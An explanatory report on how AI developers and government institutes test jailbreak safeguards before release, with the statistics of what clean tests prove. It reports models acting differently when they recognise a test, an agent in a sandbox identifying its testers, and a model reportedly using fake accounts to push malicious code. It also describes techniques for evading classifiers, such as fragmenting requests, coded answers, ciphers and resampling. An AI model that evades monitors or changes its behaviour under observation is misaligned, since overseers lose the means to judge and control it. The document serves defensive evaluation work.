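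Rerunning a fixed set of attacks on launch day is the general check that takes the least effort, though the set needs to be reasonably large. Suppose an attack got through on 10 of 200 requests before release and on 14 of the same 200 afterwards. If the requests are treated as independent, chance could easily produce that difference. If the second figure were 24, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 times, and the testers should investigate what had changed. They can also check which requests had different results. If all the new failures concern one topic, a classifier has probably lost coverage of that topic, even if the total has barely changed.

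This check depends on the testers knowing what they tested. A developer can make that easy by recording the model version, the classifiers and their thresholds, and the products covered, and by publishing a list of later changes. Without this record, an outsider who gets a different result after release cannot tell whether the safeguards have weakened or the first testers missed something.

### When the model recognises a test

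Even an exact copy of the released system may behave differently under test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one real conversation, it would give the test the higher estimate 83% of the time. The human baseline was 0.92.

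Those models were answering a direct question, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. But Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model remarked unprompted that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, misbehaviour rose in some of the tests. This is better evidence than the remarks alone, because it suggests that recognising the test affected the model's behaviour.

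A test environment can contain many clues about who is running the test. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, after trying to hide what the environment was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

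Establishing whether such clues change behaviour is much harder. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that, after the incident in its cyber test, AISI described the evidence as mixed and could not be certain how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. By October, AISI and Anthropic had both studied the incident further. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they agreed Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Both teams had the transcripts and could not settle the question, so readers cannot settle it from a published refusal rate.

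Most of this evidence concerns what models do on their own initiative, not whether they refuse harmful requests from users. A model that recognises a test might refuse more strictly than usual, making its safeguards look stronger than they are. It might instead treat the request as fictional and harmless to answer, making them look weaker. Irregular's finding that stated intent alone can turn a refusal into compliance makes both possibilities plausible, but does not show how common either is.

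Classifiers are separate from the model, so their thresholds do not change when the model suspects it is being tested. They can still do better in testing than in use, because test requests may be easier to recognise than real ones. Testers can address this by using more realistic requests. Evaluation awareness is harder to fix, because a capable model may pick up on clues that its testers have not noticed.

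If a model refuses harmful requests less often in real use than in testing, a second layer of safeguards reduces the resulting harm but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the classifiers miss 5% of harmful requests, and the model refuses 80% of those in testing but only 60% in real use. If the two layers' errors are unrelated, 1% of harmful requests get harmful answers in testing and 2% do in real use. The test understates the real rate by half, even though the classifiers work equally well in both settings.

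Testers can look for the effect by running the same attacks through ordinary customer accounts, with and without obvious signs of a test, and comparing refusal rates. If the rates are equal, the model may have recognised both versions as tests or neither, so testers cannot conclude that it was unaware. AISI's new precautions may make the problem worse when testing agents, because an agent with restricted internet access and a monitor has more reason to suspect a test than one working on an ordinary company's computer.

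### Who gets access before release

No British law gives AISI a right to any of this access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. It has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Its agreement with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, explicitly covers safeguard testing.

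The American centre, CAISI at the time, also works by voluntary agreement. Cybersecurity Dive described the centre's new evaluation arrangement with developers as a significant reversal for the Trump administration, which had earlier removed AI security reviews because it considered them too burdensome. The administration began to reconsider after Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. The standards the centre would apply were unclear.

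For some years, the two governments' access was complementary. In April 2024 they agreed to test models together and share their findings, and later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The arrangement temporarily broke down in September 2026.

In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September that AISI had not received the model, the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing. Anthropic had limited the model to a set of US organisations and promised to work with the US government on wider access, so the restriction was not aimed at AISI alone.

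On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and added that "they're American companies".

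There is a reasonable argument for letting the American government test first, since a government would want to repair any flaws a new model can find in its networks before more people have the model. But this argument supports a short delay for the second government, not its exclusion from pre-release testing. If the company launches as soon as the American review ends, the second government can start testing only when the public gets the model.

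On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the interruption for that model probably lasted at least a month.

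AISI still published its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, in the middle of the dispute. It could also have opened an account to test any publicly released model. But an account does not give a government institute deeper access, such as helpful-only models and classifier scores, or a chance to report weaknesses before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment evaluations, so the developers also stood to lose from the dispute.

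### What the law requires and what companies have promised

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than any other law now in force to requiring safeguard tests. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to document the results. Providers must also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

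The Act does not specify how many weeks testers should have or what they should see. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes into more detail, but signing it is voluntary. The Code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance some other way. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. They also agree to keep monitoring models after release, which includes giving outside evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. This comes closer than any other current rule to what AISI requested in 2024.

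California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and check whether their protections work. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer can satisfy the disclosure rule by reporting that no outsider tested the safeguards. But the state can fine a company that breaks its published framework, so a voluntary promise to test can become enforceable once it is in the framework.

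The federal process is officially voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set out a process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a broader release, and ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. Later that month, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that, according to OpenAI executives, no such framework existed yet. The government was still asking OpenAI to stagger a release.

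OpenAI then restricted GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had vetted, which Quartz (2026) described as going well beyond the order. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases and that companies decide their timing and scope. Both accounts can be accurate, because a company with no legal duty to wait may still judge it unwise to refuse, particularly after Washington had imposed export controls on a competitor's model.

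Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for the federal review and that only participating companies would see it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework requires safeguard tests or, if it does, how demanding they are. The review applies only to closed models, whose developers keep control of the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so it leaves out models whose weights anyone can download.

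The government has been firmer about what happens after release. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The article gave no legal basis for the demand. Because the demand concerns incidents, a developer that does not look for jailbreaks in its logs might have little to report.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in Washington in autumn 2026. Butcher calls it self-regulation, in line with Trump's argument that American developers should largely police themselves.

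Britain's AISI is also relying on persuasion. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out practices that it wants developers to adopt and that could later inform formal standards, but AISI stressed that it was not seeking to impose requirements.

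## Attacking the safeguards before release

Once testers have a system to attack, they usually begin with automated methods, which take the least effort. A program can send thousands of prepared requests overnight, whereas a skilled person may need days to develop one technique. Running the programs first keeps experts from spending time on weaknesses that a script could have found.

### Prepared requests and automated attackers

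The test that takes the fewest resources uses a fixed set of harmful requests, some plain and others wrapped in known jailbreak techniques. These are static attacks, which do not change in response to the model's answers. Once the set exists, running it again takes only computing time, so it suits comparisons between versions of a model. On its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

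Plain requests are worth including because they expose simple gaps that an expert looking for a sophisticated technique might overlook. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even in categories where they had safeguards.

A developer can get better at passing a fixed set of attacks without getting better at stopping new ones. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this. As a precaution, when they compared classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attacks by human red-teamers, they left out everyone whose attacks had ever been used to train the classifiers, so the classifiers could not benefit from knowing a particular attacker's habits. But testing on recorded attacks still doesn't show how a live attacker would respond to being blocked.

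In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps revising the attack in response to the model's answers. The attacker can be a person or a program, and the usual starting point for a program is to have one model write attacks on another. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it to devise new ones, including attacks spread over a long conversation. They used the results to train their classifiers. A developer that trains classifiers this way needs a different attacker for the final test, because the classifiers have already learned from the first one.

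More persistent attack programs keep trying after the safeguards block them. SC Media reported that when Anthropic tested Fable 5, the attacking program had 400 turns and could return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards stopped it. Intensive automated attacks found universal jailbreaks during OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6, and the company then improved its safeguards' coverage of them. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated attacks can therefore find serious weaknesses that a developer may miss if it relies on human attackers alone.

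The programs still depend on people to choose the tasks, the grader and the starting techniques. A badly chosen starting point can produce a huge number of attempts and no useful findings. In November 2026, AISI published a case study on how the choice of attacks can make tests of a monitoring system misleading.

### Expert red teams and outside bodies

Human experts cost far more per attempt, but they can work out why a safeguard fails and design an attack to exploit that weakness. Anthropic's first classifier system used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, and Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that beat it. In one, attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and had the model reassemble them. In the other, they had the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to the output classifier, which had not seen the question.

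These attacks also made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues used two of them on Claude Opus 4 and tested it on difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing would score 25%, because each question has four options, so the second attack left the model little better than chance. An attacker would gain much less from that model than from an unrestricted one. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability even less.

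An expert team is small, and its results depend heavily on its instructions. If the team stops at its first universal jailbreak, the developer gets an estimate of how long an expert needs to find one. If the team looks for as many weaknesses as possible, the developer learns of more weaknesses to fix, but the hours the team spent become a poor guide to the effort a real attacker would need.

Developers also have outside organizations attack their safeguards. AISI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs attacked prototypes of Anthropic's first classifiers, and AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI attacked versions of the later ones. Outside testers are more independent, and those that test several companies' models can compare the safeguards. A developer cannot easily do this because its rivals will not give it the same access. But AISI's public trends report describes general patterns and does not compare named models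 or developers, so customers cannot use it to choose the safer product.

### Paying outsiders to attack a prototype

A private bug bounty brings in more attackers, and a greater variety of them, than a developer could employ. Anthropic ran one for two months on a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers before it published the method in early 2025. The classifiers are named after a constitution, a written list of rules on what content to allow and block. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model uses the rules to generate many harmless and harmful examples, and Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on them. The output classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway.

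About 800 people applied to attack the defences, Anthropic invited 405, and roughly 183 actively took part. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a description of how the defences fitted together. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it answered. After a first submission, they could learn which answers had passed and try once more.

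The researchers used usage logs and participants' reported hours to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually gives the figure as more than 3,000. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. That rate is low for skilled work because a bounty mainly pays for successes, so time spent on failed attempts usually goes unpaid.

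None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of a helpful-only model's. Nine reports contained more than six answers at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained more than five, and the best participant reached six only by combining several reports. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the result considerably.

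The researchers used the best participant's record to illustrate why partial success might not be enough for a real attacker. They imagined a weapons process with many steps and gave the attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the attacker needed detailed answers at ten steps, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting them all would be about 0.6%. The researchers present this model as an illustration, not an estimate. The steps are unlikely to be independent, since a technique that works on one question will often work on a similar one, and an attacker who fails at a step can try again.

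A bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers had put robustness ahead of everything else, and no company could sell a product that refused so many requests. The bounty was good evidence that classifiers could hold off a large group of motivated attackers, but not that they could do so in a usable product.

The payment rules also affected what people found. An answer earned its reward once it had half the detail of the helpful-only model's answer, so participants had little reason to improve it further. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading. Participants swapped in vaguer terms and also drew out very long answers that collected points through their length. The researchers concluded that the grading, rather than the classifiers, appeared to be the weakest part of the test.

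Cunningham and colleagues describe how Anthropic changed the terms for later bounties. It raised the top prize to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, and added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the helpful-only model's detail. It also gave participants sample questions with the grading rubrics, which improved the quality of their reports. Because some participants may have joined for reasons other than red-teaming, the researchers counted queries only from accounts whose queries the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time.

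Paying mainly for universal jailbreaks encourages people to look for the most dangerous failures. But it gives someone whose technique works on only two or three questions less reason to report it, so the developer may miss an early sign of a more serious weakness.

### The revised system and the public challenge

After the private bounty, Anthropic built a version that was practical to run. This version used smaller classifiers, widened the list of harmless content and blocked only content about chemical weapons. Anthropic then ran an automated test with about 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, including some it had designed to get around classifiers. It reported that 86% of these attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

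The classifiers now inconvenienced users much less. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The 86% figure depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. They discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so all the remaining prompts could work on a model without safeguards. When they replayed a sample of prompts from the private bounty on a model with refusal training but no classifiers, only about 14% succeeded. The two tests used different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and different pass marks, but most of the gap probably comes from the prompts, so an attack success rate means little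 unless the reader knows how the testers selected the attacks.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the revised system. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told them immediately whether an answer had passed. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, and they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Two days in, the company added cash prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

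Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's technique borderline, because the participant had to change it substantially for some questions and supply parts of the answer to the last one. The other two got detailed answers to every question by methods that did not qualify as universal. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000, about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time.

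The public found a universal jailbreak in a week, while the private testers had not found one in two months. The public's most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing harmful words with innocent ones. These methods were not especially new, and people in the private bounty had also tried encodings and role-play. But the public attacked a system that refused far fewer harmless requests, and got instant feedback on every answer. We therefore can't tell from these two tests how much of the difference came from having a larger and more varied crowd.

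A later result suggests that the change in the system mattered a lot. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original two-classifier design and set it to refuse only about 0.1% of conversations in an ordinary sample. In a private bounty, red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight target questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, after an average of 27 hours of work. Higher prizes may have helped, but a private group could evidently find universal jailbreaks once the classifiers had to allow nearly all ordinary conversations.

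Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. A real attacker would have no grader and could check an answer only by following the instructions. On a live product, Anthropic could also investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers and fix a weakness during the attack, but it chose not to change the classifiers during the challenge. However, a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to report a success.

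### Testing one layer or the whole system

Testers can attack each safeguard separately or all of them together. Anthropic's researchers did some of both by running a 10% sample of the prompts from their private bounty on versions of the system with different safeguards switched on. They counted an attack as successful when the answer had at least half as much detail as the helpful-only model's answer.

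| Safeguards running | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave a useful answer to only 16% of the prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* suggests that participants had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, and so got answers to different questions. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that refusal training let through, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest.

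This comparison understates the value of refusal training by making it look almost useless. The participants wrote these prompts for a complete system that included refusal training, so they had already avoided obviously harmful wording. An attacker facing a different combination of layers would write different prompts. To measure what one layer contributes against determined people, a red team has to attack the system afresh with that layer switched off, which takes much more work than replaying old attempts.

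Testing layers separately can also miss failures in the connections between them. During the private bounty, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after each flag. A test of the classifier alone would have counted those answers as successful blocks. Cunningham and colleagues report other infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the whole system.

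The attacks that used coded language exposed a different weakness. The output classifier checked answers without the questions that prompted them, so it could pass a harmful answer that looked harmless on its own. More training on answers alone would not have supplied the missing context, so Anthropic changed the design.

### Anthropic's successor system

The new design replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of an answer together with the conversation that led to it. The first version used 50% more compute than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by running a check that needs little compute on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the main model produces anyway. On real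 traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier.

In the bounties on these systems, the researchers mainly counted high-risk vulnerabilities, the attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Computing cost, with the old design as 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
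| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final version needs less computation. If the rebuilt design added about as much computation to running a model as the 2025 system did, the final version adds only about 1%, which is little enough for a developer to run it on every conversation. The final version refused one query in 2,000 when the researchers ran it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

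The gain in robustness is less certain. The final version had about a quarter as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query as the old design. But with so few vulnerabilities, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half the questions between bounties, and stopped using credits to pay for participants' queries. People who can query a model freely may send more low-effort attempts, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the safeguards were no stronger.

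Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in even half the detail the unprotected model gives. This result is better than the prototype's in 2025 because the system refused almost no ordinary requests.

Results from the two-stage version suggest that a bounty alone is not enough. Paid participants sent several hundred thousand queries, but none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in about as much detail as an unprotected model. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, although it makes the bounty results less reassuring.

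### Expert time as a measure of progress

Since experts keep finding jailbreaks, AISI also measures how long it takes to find them. By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. AISI says these jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. They were therefore more useful to an attacker than the two attacks that had greatly reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy.

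In at least one case, the time needed to get past a system's safeguards rose about 40-fold. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public vulnerability in the earlier system, while an expert testing the later one needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI calls the systems Model A and Model B and does not identify them or their developers.

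The comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended domains, and the starting point was very low because a published attack still worked on the earlier system. A developer could achieve much of that increase by blocking published attacks. AISI also cautions that its measure records whether the model complied, not whether the information was accurate or usable by a novice. It expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

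Progress elsewhere was much slower. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks could still defeat some very recent systems, and jailbreaks were often much easier to find for requests outside biology. This is partly due to spending choices, since a developer may build an extra classifier for biology but not for other subjects. Biology may also be easier to defend because some kinds of misuse resemble fewer legitimate requests, so a developer can block more without upsetting honest users.

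AISI found little evidence that more capable models are automatically harder to attack. It compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to exploit if it understands a language or code that a weaker classifier does not. AISI attributes most of the difference between systems to the effort developers put into building and testing defences.

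AISI's red team has published regularly since then, but none of the work it had listed by 23 November 2026 updates the 40-fold comparison. The seven-hour figure still describes a system from 2025. The automated technique of February 2026 also makes expert hours a less complete measure, because a program can do some of the searching.

### What developers report about current models

Anthropic and OpenAI report their recent safeguard tests in different units. Anthropic said its bounty for Fable 5 involved about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. It also gave the outcome, which SC Media reported as no universal jailbreaks and two that worked only on specific tasks. These counts do not show how serious each jailbreak was. Anthropic released an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreak severity when it redeployed Fable 5.

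OpenAI says that attackers will find GPT-6 Astra much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, even on longer tasks. It bases this claim on offline tests and on a programme in which internal and external testers look for jailbreaks, which the company then fixes. The 91.5% refusal rate is the most precise evidence for the improvement.

The 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse and the 5.4% success rate of Anthropic's automated attacker against Fable 5 do not show which model is better protected. OpenAI presents its figure as evidence of better refusal training, so it may not include the effect of the classifiers, and a model can fail to refuse without giving real help. Anthropic's attacker could adapt over hundreds of turns, though the company says that its tasks were mostly simple.

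Comparisons between one company's models are more reliable, provided that the company has kept the test the same. The success rate of Anthropic's automated attacker fell from 56.6% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 5.4% on Fable 5, and OpenAI's refusal rate rose by more than 30 percentage points from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Both companies probably made known attack techniques harder to use, but neither comparison measures how long it would take to find a new one.

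In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which again has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A universal jailbreak could therefore give an ordinary customer abilities that Anthropic otherwise reserves for approved organisations. To judge that risk, an outsider needs to know who attacked the safeguards, how long they spent, what access they had and which attacks worked. If the developer fixed a weakness, the outsider also needs to know whether anyone attacked the fixed version, since a patch may stop only the exact attack that the testers reported.

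## What a test without a break can show

If testers attack the final version of a model's safeguards and nobody gets through, the result is more reassuring when they made many separate attempts and when real attackers will try the same kinds of attack.

### The bound from zero successes

The easiest case to analyse is one in which attempts behave like lottery tickets. Each has the same probability p of breaking the safeguards, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a clean result unlikely, so a clean result counts against high values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

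(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 independent attempts produce no break, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million similar attempts would produce about 10,000 successes. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but this test cannot show that. Lowering the upper limit to one success in 10 million attempts would require about 30 million attempts without a break.

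Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no case of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. In safeguard testing, that depends largely on the grader. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If graders missed breaks at that rate, 3,000 attempts with no recorded break would be consistent with a true break rate as high as about 0.13%.

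A test that finds no failures is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public benchmark. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1% of such prompts or on 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the 1% rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher one drops only to about 44%, so the developer has learned very little about which is correct.

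Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 prompts, but Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as a practical limit. Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for failures too rare to detect in a test of that size.

### Counting separate attempts

The n in the formula counts independent attempts, and a test usually has fewer of these than prompts. Testers often write a few dozen templates and produce many variants of each. If a model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the others.

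Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. m is the number of variants per template, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 variants per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that handles the grouping directly.

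Testers also have to say whether they are counting prompts or answers. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic used 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and found that four prompts produced at least one answer worse than a standard refusal. This implies that the true rate for prompts is between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the rate for answers is closer to what users experience, and Kaur points out that Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad.

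### Trying the same thing again

A language model's output is partly random, so a request that the model usually refuses may occasionally get through. If a technique works 1% of the time, the chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 tries, that chance rises to about 95%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

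Grading errors may account for some of this increase. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that grading errors do not explain most of the result for Llama, but a test with this many samples needs an extremely accurate grader.

Tries are often not independent. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so an attacker who resends a blocked message word for word will be blocked again. Rewording it can make a big difference. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to evade the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the best paraphrase raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, another of the five models, from less than one in a million to 19%. Account bans reduce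 an attacker's chances, because the attacker may lose access long before the hundredth try.

Requests also differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request works 1% of the time, or that one request in 100 always works and the rest never do. With a hundred tries per request, about 63% of requests would work at least once in the first case, but only 1% would in the second.

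In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 tries at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted how many requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. The obvious method estimates a success rate for each request and applies the repetition formula. But a request that never succeeded in 100 tries gets an estimated rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it never will. This method missed the true figure by 12 percentage points on average.

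Feng and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the spread of success rates across requests. In their statistical model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N tries shrinks in proportion to N^−α, where α comes from the fit. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 times as many tries would cut that share to a tenth of its size. The average error fell to 1.7 points, though one prediction was 6 points too low. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success over repeated tries follows such a clean power law, so predictions far beyond the tested range are less certain.

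### Why the bound does not cover deliberate attackers

The zero-success bound applies to attempts drawn at random from the same source as the test. Attackers choose their attempts and look for whatever the testers missed. Suppose a weakness affects one in 100,000 of the prompts that a test might include. A test of 3,000 prompts has a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker who discovers the weakness will use it every time and could have a success rate close to 100%. Kaur argues mathematically that, without some assumption linking test prompts to real ones, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

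Attackers also learn from each refusal, so a fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Once one person succeeds, others can copy the method. The number of harmful answers then depends on how many people copy it and how quickly the developer notices, neither of which the testers measured.

Participants in the bug bounty for Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak. Each participant's attempts built on earlier ones, so it would be meaningless to divide 3 by 100,000 to get a maximum success rate of 0.003%. Kaur argues that a whole campaign by an adaptive attacker should count as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts. A second trial would need different people who start from scratch and share no notes with the first group.

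Samples are very small when each campaign counts as one trial. If one campaign finds no break, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a similar campaign would succeed is 95%. After five independent campaigns with no break, the bound is still 45%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 campaigns with no break, which is more than any developer is likely to pay for.

This makes expert testing look weaker than it is, because the bound ignores the team's skill. Kaur suggests measuring how often a team breaks systems that are known to be weak. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, and a developer thinks its system is equally likely to be weak or strong. If the team fails, the probability that the system is weak drops from 50% to 10%. One campaign can therefore provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. But if the same team also breaks 85% of strong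 systems, a failure lowers the probability only to 40%. Kaur's rates are illustrative, and the rate for strong systems is particularly hard to estimate because someone must first establish that a system is strong.

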